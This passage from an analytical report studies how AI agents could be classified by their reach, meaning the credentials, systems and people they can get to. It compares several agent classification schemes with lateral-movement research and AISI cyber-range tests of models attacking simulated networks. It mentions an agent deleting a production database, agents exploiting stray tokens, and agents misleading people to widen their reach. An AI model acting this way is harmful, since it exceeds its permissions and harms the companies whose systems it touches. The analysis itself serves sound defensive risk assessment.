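But the developer could satisfy the rule again by letting the agent read only text from trusted colleagues. The agent would then be [BC], like Meta's example of a coding agent that can change production systems. It could still delete the database by mistake, as the PocketOS agent did without any known attacker. Meta says the rule does not sufficiently protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

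An agent's combination can also change during a session. Meta allows an agent to start as [AC] and then gain access to internal systems if the software first disables the agent's outside communication. An agent that finds a token halfway through a task gains [B] without this step, possibly without anyone noticing that its class has changed.

### Risk lists and identity standards

Two other projects are relevant but don't sort agents into classes. In December 2025, OWASP (2025), a community that publishes security guidance, released a list of ten risks for agentic applications. VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* lists all ten. Three concern what an agent does with its access: tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, and unexpected code execution. Four concern what influences the agent: agent goal hijacking, memory and context poisoning,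 agentic supply-chain vulnerabilities, and insecure inter-agent communication. The other three are cascading failures, human-agent trust exploitation, and rogue agents.

The production token is most relevant to identity and privilege abuse, a risk that Aikido, a security company, says includes agents reusing powerful credentials inherited from their users. But the test agent already had a shell and a staging token, so a reviewer would probably have ticked that risk anyway. Reviewers can use the list as a reminder to look for credentials, but it has no grade that rises when they find one.

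America's standards agency, NIST, is working on how services should identify agents and decide what they may do. In February 2026 it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes a demonstration with commercial technology that would lead to a practical guide, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a talk on the next steps on 10 November 2026.

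### One agent under each scheme

| Scheme | Main input | What it labels | Staging token only | Production token added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | user's role | a product's design or one configuration of it | L4 | L4 |
| AI Agent Index | published tools, settings and controls | product | chat application, L1–L4 | no change |
| AWS | who starts and approves the work | deployment | Scope 3 | Scope 3 |
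| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | autonomy, effects, goals and breadth of skill | deployment in principle, model with tools in their examples | E.2 | E.3 |
| Meta | inputs, access and actions in a session | one session of a deployment | [AC], may work alone | [ABC], needs supervision |
| OWASP | none, as it lists risks | no agent | no class | no class |

The index entry in the table is the one for Claude Code, the closest match to the test agent.

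A scheme can label deployments without taking the token into account, as AWS's scopes do. The two schemes whose classifications do change with the token are coarse. Under Meta's rule, an agent that already has property B is classified the same way if it gains a hundred more production tokens. Neither scheme includes a procedure for finding credentials, so the result depends on what the assessor already knows. PocketOS's founder, who thought his token could only manage web addresses, might have recorded that the agent had access to a sensitive system, but not that it could delete the database.

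### Why designers leave reach out

A developer can document the tools in a product but can't know what every customer keeps on the same machine. Staufer and colleagues describe this problem with HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which companies build their own agents. HubSpot can't anticipate every deployment, and its customers can't inspect how the underlying model behaves. An agent may also require approval while someone is building it but run without approval once automatic triggers start it, so Staufer and colleagues give Breeze L1 to L3 during design and L5 when it runs on those triggers. HubSpot's documents show this difference, but no public document lists the credentials on each customer's machines.

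A label also has to stay accurate long enough for people to use it. A product label can stay accurate until the developer releases a new version, but one based on what the agent can reach could become wrong whenever someone saved a password or an administrator attached a role to the machine. Two customers with identical software might also need different labels. A developer could test the product in a standard environment, as Chen and colleagues did with their outcome portfolio, but the result would describe only the accounts set up for the test.

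Feng and colleagues also left reach out because they wanted to show that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its skill and surroundings. In their running example, they keep the model, tools and computer the same and change only the user's role. If access to more systems also raised an agent's autonomy level, the scale would mix two choices that developers can make independently.

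AWS's guidance on securing agents recommends limiting reach with separate, fixed controls outside the model that determine which tools it can use and what data it can reach. The scopes help a company decide how strict those controls should be. This division is sensible if the controls cover every route, but a company that chose them by scope alone would choose the same ones for both versions of the test agent.

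Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, for which an independent body would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A fixed label is hard to maintain when the environment keeps changing. The developer might have to renew the certificate if the tools or environment changed. If a new file on the disk counted as a change, a busy developer's certificate could lapse every day. Otherwise, the certificate would remain valid even after someone saved the production token to the disk. The certifying body would probably miss the token anyway, because it would test a private copy of the agent supplied by the developer, not the copy on the customer's machine.

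## Would classification by reach put every agent in one class?

It would if the classes came from the plain closure and the closure included everything an agent might persuade people to do. Almost any useful agent would then reach almost everything, so a reviewer would learn nothing from its class. Every way to avoid this requires someone to choose a limit, such as which outcomes matter or how many steps count, and a different limit can put the same agent in a different class.

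The objection goes like this:

1. Most useful agents can run code or send messages.
2. Through code and messages, an agent connects to people and services that can do almost anything.
3. An agent's reach includes whatever those people and services can do.
4. Nearly every useful agent therefore reaches nearly everything, so a class based on reach can't tell one agent from another.

It is hard to deny that most useful agents run code or send messages, since even the read-only coding agent sends its answers to a developer. The replies deny other parts of the argument:

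| Reply | What it denies |
|---|---|
| Fix a list of outcomes | that agents with very large closures must look alike |
| Limit the number of steps | that distant items count as much as near ones |
| Weight the steps by probability or cost | that an agent either reaches an item or doesn't |
| Count the principals who must take part | that an outcome is within an agent's reach if it needs somebody else's help |
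| Use known behaviour | that people and services will do for an agent whatever they are able to do |

The claim about connections is partly a matter of fact, and researchers have measured how far access spreads in company networks.

### How far access spreads in company networks

The best evidence for the objection, though fairly old, is *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009), which studied an organisation with 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts over eight and a half days in March 2007. Its graph has an arrow from each machine to every account that logged in there, because an intruder who controls the machine can act as those accounts. Other arrows run from accounts to the groups they belong to, and from accounts and groups to the machines they administer. An intruder can follow these arrows from machine to machine, collecting accounts along the way. *Heat-ray* calls this an identity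 snowball attack.

From 981 of 1,000 randomly chosen machines, an intruder could gain control of more than 1,000 others, so a class defined as "can reach more than 1,000 machines" would have contained nearly every machine. The researchers kept exact numbers above 1,000 confidential, so we can't tell whether the intruder could control half a percent of the organisation's machines or all of them.

But the same study shows that a company can undo this. The researchers looked for changes that would shrink the closures without stopping anyone from working. The first round, which included taking administrative rights away from groups with thousands of members, cut the 981 machines to 453. After ten rounds only 41 were left, and the same class would have separated them from the other 959.

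This kind of analysis is now standard practice in companies, according to *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026), which traces it back to *Heat-ray*. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions in a company network. SpecterOps (2025), which makes BloodHound, a popular tool for this analysis, claims that on average more than 70% of the users in such a network have a route to its most powerful accounts, but the datasheet containing the claim gives no method. XM Cyber, another vendor, says intruders could compromise 75% of an organisation's critical assets, and 94% of those within four steps.

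These figures suggest that access usually spreads widely but does not extend to almost everything. Up to 30% of users had no route to the highest level of access, and a quarter of the critical assets were out of reach.

Powell (2019), in *The epidemiology of lateral movement*, found a quite different pattern in a real Windows network of 3,791 systems, which he reduced to 3,389 by merging similar ones. He drew an arrow from one system to another if an administrator account on the first also worked on the second. On average, a system led to just under three others, and no system was more than five steps from any it could reach. Powell concludes that it is hard to move around much in this network by chaining logins.

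That first graph leaves out the accounts of logged-in users, which *Heat-ray* includes. Powell adds them later in his study and describes them as the main source of credentials for powerful network accounts. So part of the difference between the two networks may come from what each study counted. Powell also warns that his numbers describe only one network.

An agent that runs commands under a developer's account starts roughly where these intruders do. It may also find access that nobody knows about. SpecterOps' *State of Attack Path Management* (2025) describes companies where every ordinary user had administrator rights on every workstation, sometimes for years. Nobody noticed because the users never used those rights.

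### A fixed list of outcomes

With a fixed list of outcomes, like the one Chen and colleagues used, two agents can fall into different classes even if both have very large closures.

Suppose the company in the nine-item example cares only about its customer data and its bank account. The coding agent reaches the customer data, while the version that can also read the phone's text messages reaches both. The plain closures, with seven and nine items, make the two agents look much more alike than they are.

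The list is arbitrary. If it contained the deploy token and the pipeline instead, both agents would reach everything on it. A long, general list can still put most agents in one class. Of the 13 configurations that Chen and colleagues examined, 11 could bring about roughly nine-tenths or more of the 599 outcomes. Those 11 differed mostly in how often the agent needed somebody else's approval.

### A limit on the number of steps

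With a limit of two steps, the agent in the example reaches three items: the repository, the deploy token and the pipeline. With a limit of five, it reaches seven items. A limit therefore separates agents that can reach the customer data in a few steps from those that would need many.

Distance matters because a route with fewer steps leaves an attacker less chance of failing or getting caught. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) gives this as the reason BloodHound looks for the route with the fewest steps. But it is hard to say where to set a limit on steps. According to XM Cyber figures reported by eSecurity Planet, 63% of critical assets are one step from the initial breach, 81% are within two and 94% are within four. If those are all shares of the assets that intruders could reach, a limit of four would leave out only 6% of them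 and change very little. A limit of one would leave out more than a third, but it would also ignore routes that intruders do use, such as the four-step route to Mat Honan's Twitter account.

The result also depends on what the analyst counts as a step. In the *Heat-ray* graph, moving from one machine to another takes two arrows, one from the machine to an account and one from the account to the next machine. It takes three if the rights come through a group. In Powell's graph the same move takes one arrow. With a limit of two arrows, an intruder could move at most once in the first graph and twice in the second.

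A step limit also counts easy and hard steps equally. Reading a token in an open file takes an agent a moment, while breaking into a well-protected server may take it a day.

### Weights on the steps

An analyst can instead estimate how likely each step is to succeed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every step in the nine-item example succeeds with the same probability p and that the steps are independent. The chance of reaching an item k steps away is then pᵏ:

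| Item | Steps away | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy token | 1 | 50% | 90% |
| Pipeline | 2 | 25% | 81% |
| Cloud role | 3 | 13% | 73% |
| Customer data, mailbox | 4 | 6% | 66% |
| Supplier account | 5 | 3% | 59% |

Only the agent's skill differs between the two columns; the company's systems are the same. A class based on these numbers therefore depends on the agent as well as its surroundings. The table also shows the problem with a step limit, because the skilled agent is more likely to get into the supplier account, five steps away, than the less skilled agent is to use the token immediately available to it.

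Weights separate agents that the plain closure would group together, but someone has to choose a threshold. If a reviewer counts every item an agent has at least a 50% chance of reaching, the less skilled agent reaches two (the repository it already has and the token) and the more skilled agent reaches seven. With a 5% threshold, the counts are six and seven.

In practice, the steps depend on one another. An intruder caught at the second step won't get to try the third, and an agent that handles one kind of server well will probably handle the next one well too. Agents can also retry a failed step. If the less skilled agent had four independent attempts at each step, its chance of reaching the customer data would rise from 6% to 77%, so the weights depend on how long the agent is allowed to keep trying.

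It is also unclear where the weights should come from. *Breaking The Attack Graph* (Simakov, 2018) weights each connection between two computers by the probability that a particular user logs in that way, estimated from past logins. This helps to detect unusual activity, but a route that nobody normally uses would get a low weight even if it worked. *Heat-ray* had about 4.5 million arrows, too many to weight by hand, so Dunagan and colleagues used machine learning to estimate how difficult each arrow would be to remove. Even with feedback from a person, its estimates were wrong for about a fifth of the arrows they tested. Estimating how hard each arrow would be for an agent to use might be no easier.

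### How agents' skill changed during 2026

Tests on simulated networks give some idea of how much skill matters. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built one called "The Last Ones", in which an agent has to complete a 32-step attack on a small company with about 20 machines. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. A newer version of the same model then finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and it also completed a second network that no model had solved before. That summer, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with AISI's American counterpart, compared several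 models on "The Last Ones":

| Model | Average step reached, of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Leading American models | 28.5 |

The network was the same for all of them, so their reach differed because of the models.

On a long route, a small improvement at each step can greatly increase the chance of finishing. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, an agent would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish 3 runs in 10, and a 98.4% chance to finish 6 in 10. Under the same assumptions, Mythos Preview would have completed about 18 steps on average in April, but it completed 22. Its failures therefore came later in the route than this model predicts, perhaps because the later steps were harder or because runs reached their compute limit.

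The change is sharper on Zero Energy, a harder test that simulates a company network with stronger security and, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no deliberately planted way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that weren't cut short.

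Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several good reasons not to read too much into this. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human or AI team was responding to the attack, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network also had no cloud services or real users. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

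Even so, the result shows that a graph can understate an agent's reach. The designers hadn't planted a route, so a graph of the routes they intended would have put the target outside every agent's closure, but the newer models found a route anyway. A more skilled agent can therefore find routes the analyst didn't know about, as well as follow the known ones more easily.

Zero Energy also shows that weighting steps by cost can put two models in different classes even when both can reach the target. A typical successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, so a $200 budget would usually put the target within reach of only GPT-6.2 Astra.

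### Counting the principals who must take part

Suppose the company in the nine-item example requires a second person to approve each release. The agent can then reach three items alone and another four with the reviewer's help. Reaching the bank account requires three participants: the agent, the reviewer and the owner of the phone. Counting participants therefore distinguishes an agent that can take the customer data alone from one that needs a colleague to agree, even if both could eventually get it.

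The choice of who counts as a participant is arbitrary here, since some reviewers approve everything without reading it. A company could test its reviewers by occasionally sending them requests they should refuse, and stop counting anyone who approves one as a participant.

Persuasion is a harder case. Authority includes effects that come about through other people, so persuasion belongs in it. But if an analyst adds a rule that anyone who can send a person a message gains whatever that person can do, then in the first round the read-only coding agent gains everything the developer can do. The developer can write to the owner of the phone, so the agent gains the phone in the second round and the bank account soon after. A chatbot with no tools would also reach all nine items, so classification by reach would put every agent in one class, as the objection claims.

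Leaving persuasion out altogether would also be a mistake, because the attack on Mat Honan began with phone calls to support staff. The intruders didn't need to be very persuasive, because they had the details that staff accepted as proof of identity. An analyst can write this as an ordinary rule with conditions, such as "billing address and four card digits give the Apple account". A similar rule covers the support teams that let Amft and colleagues back into accounts because the researchers could read the registered mailbox. A closure can include what a help desk's procedures allow without assuming that anybody can talk anyone into anything.

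The remaining route is to persuade people to do things that the procedures forbid. Whether this works depends on the person, the message, and how many people the agent can write to. If each of 20 employees had a 5% chance of complying, and they decided independently, at least one would comply 64% of the time. (In practice, one suspicious employee might warn the rest.) An agent with access to the company's mailing list could therefore be a bigger risk than a more persuasive one that talks to a single developer.

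It seems best to treat a persuaded person as an extra participant and report an agent's reach both with and without that person. The original coding agent reaches seven items alone, and nine if it misleads the phone's owner. A chatbot whose only reader is one careful developer reaches nothing alone, however much it might achieve by deceiving her, so the two agents stay in different classes.

### Known behaviour on the route

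Known checks, such as a pipeline that refuses unapproved releases, keep apart agents whose permissions are identical but whose surroundings react differently.

Experiments with automated defenders indicate how much those reactions can matter. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), attacking agents succeeded 41% to 100% of the time in simulated networks that didn't respond to them. The researchers then added a defending agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The attacker ended up with none of the 15 machines on one network. On another, it took three times as long to break in and compromised 45% fewer machines.

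The analyst has to decide which safeguards to count as limits on an agent's reach. The analyst can reasonably count a fixed check in the pipeline, because it will treat every agent the same way. A defender that contains today's attackers may fail against a more skilled model, so it is reasonable to leave the defender out until somebody has tested it against the model being classified.

### How long a class stays accurate

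One new file, such as the deploy token in the repository, can move an agent from the bottom of a scale to near the top.

Some connections change much faster than others. In the organisation that Dunagan and colleagues studied, membership of security groups rarely changed, but people logged in and out all day. The researchers therefore assumed the worst, that anyone who logged in to a machine during the eight and a half days would do so again. Even when they assumed instead that every login's credential disappeared immediately after use, an intruder in the median case could take over more than 700 machines within a day and more than 1,000 within four days.

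Wide reach was therefore fairly stable in that organisation. Narrow reach is more fragile, because one carelessly placed file can suddenly move an agent that reaches almost nothing into a much higher class, while an agent that already reaches everything can't move up. Unfortunately, the agents with narrow reach are also the ones a company most wants to keep in a low class.

Calculated closures can also change when nothing in the company has changed. In July 2024, Microsoft disclosed that some VMware servers, which run many virtual machines, gave administrator rights to any Active Directory group called "ESX Admins". SpecterOps explains that an intruder with permission to create groups could create one with that name and join it. Until the disclosure, every closure that contained this permission had been too small because it left out those administrator rights.

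The marking procedure is fast enough to run often, but collecting the data for it is harder. The systems that supplied the data for *Heat-ray* had taken several person-years to build, and even they checked administrators' rights only periodically. A company could reasonably recompute an agent's class whenever somebody changes a permission, and scan the agent's machine for new credentials every day.

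If the class also reflects skill, the company has to test again whenever the model changes. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" twice as often as the earlier one, but the model's name stayed the same, so users could have missed the change. Help Net Security reports that the National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

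Reporting a range would be more honest than reporting one number. Suppose the repository contains no credentials on Monday, somebody saves the token there on Tuesday, and the company starts to require approval for releases on Wednesday. The agent's reach goes from one item to seven and then to three, a range of one to seven. Anyone deciding how closely to supervise the agent should use the upper end, because the PocketOS agent needed only nine seconds. The lower end shows how small the agent's reach can be when nobody has left credentials where it can find them.

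The range has to cover a stated period and include only what was present during it. If it allowed for every file somebody might save one day, it would run from one item to nine for almost any agent, and almost every agent would again fall into one class. *Heat-ray* used a period of a little over a week, which could miss an administrator who logs in once a month.
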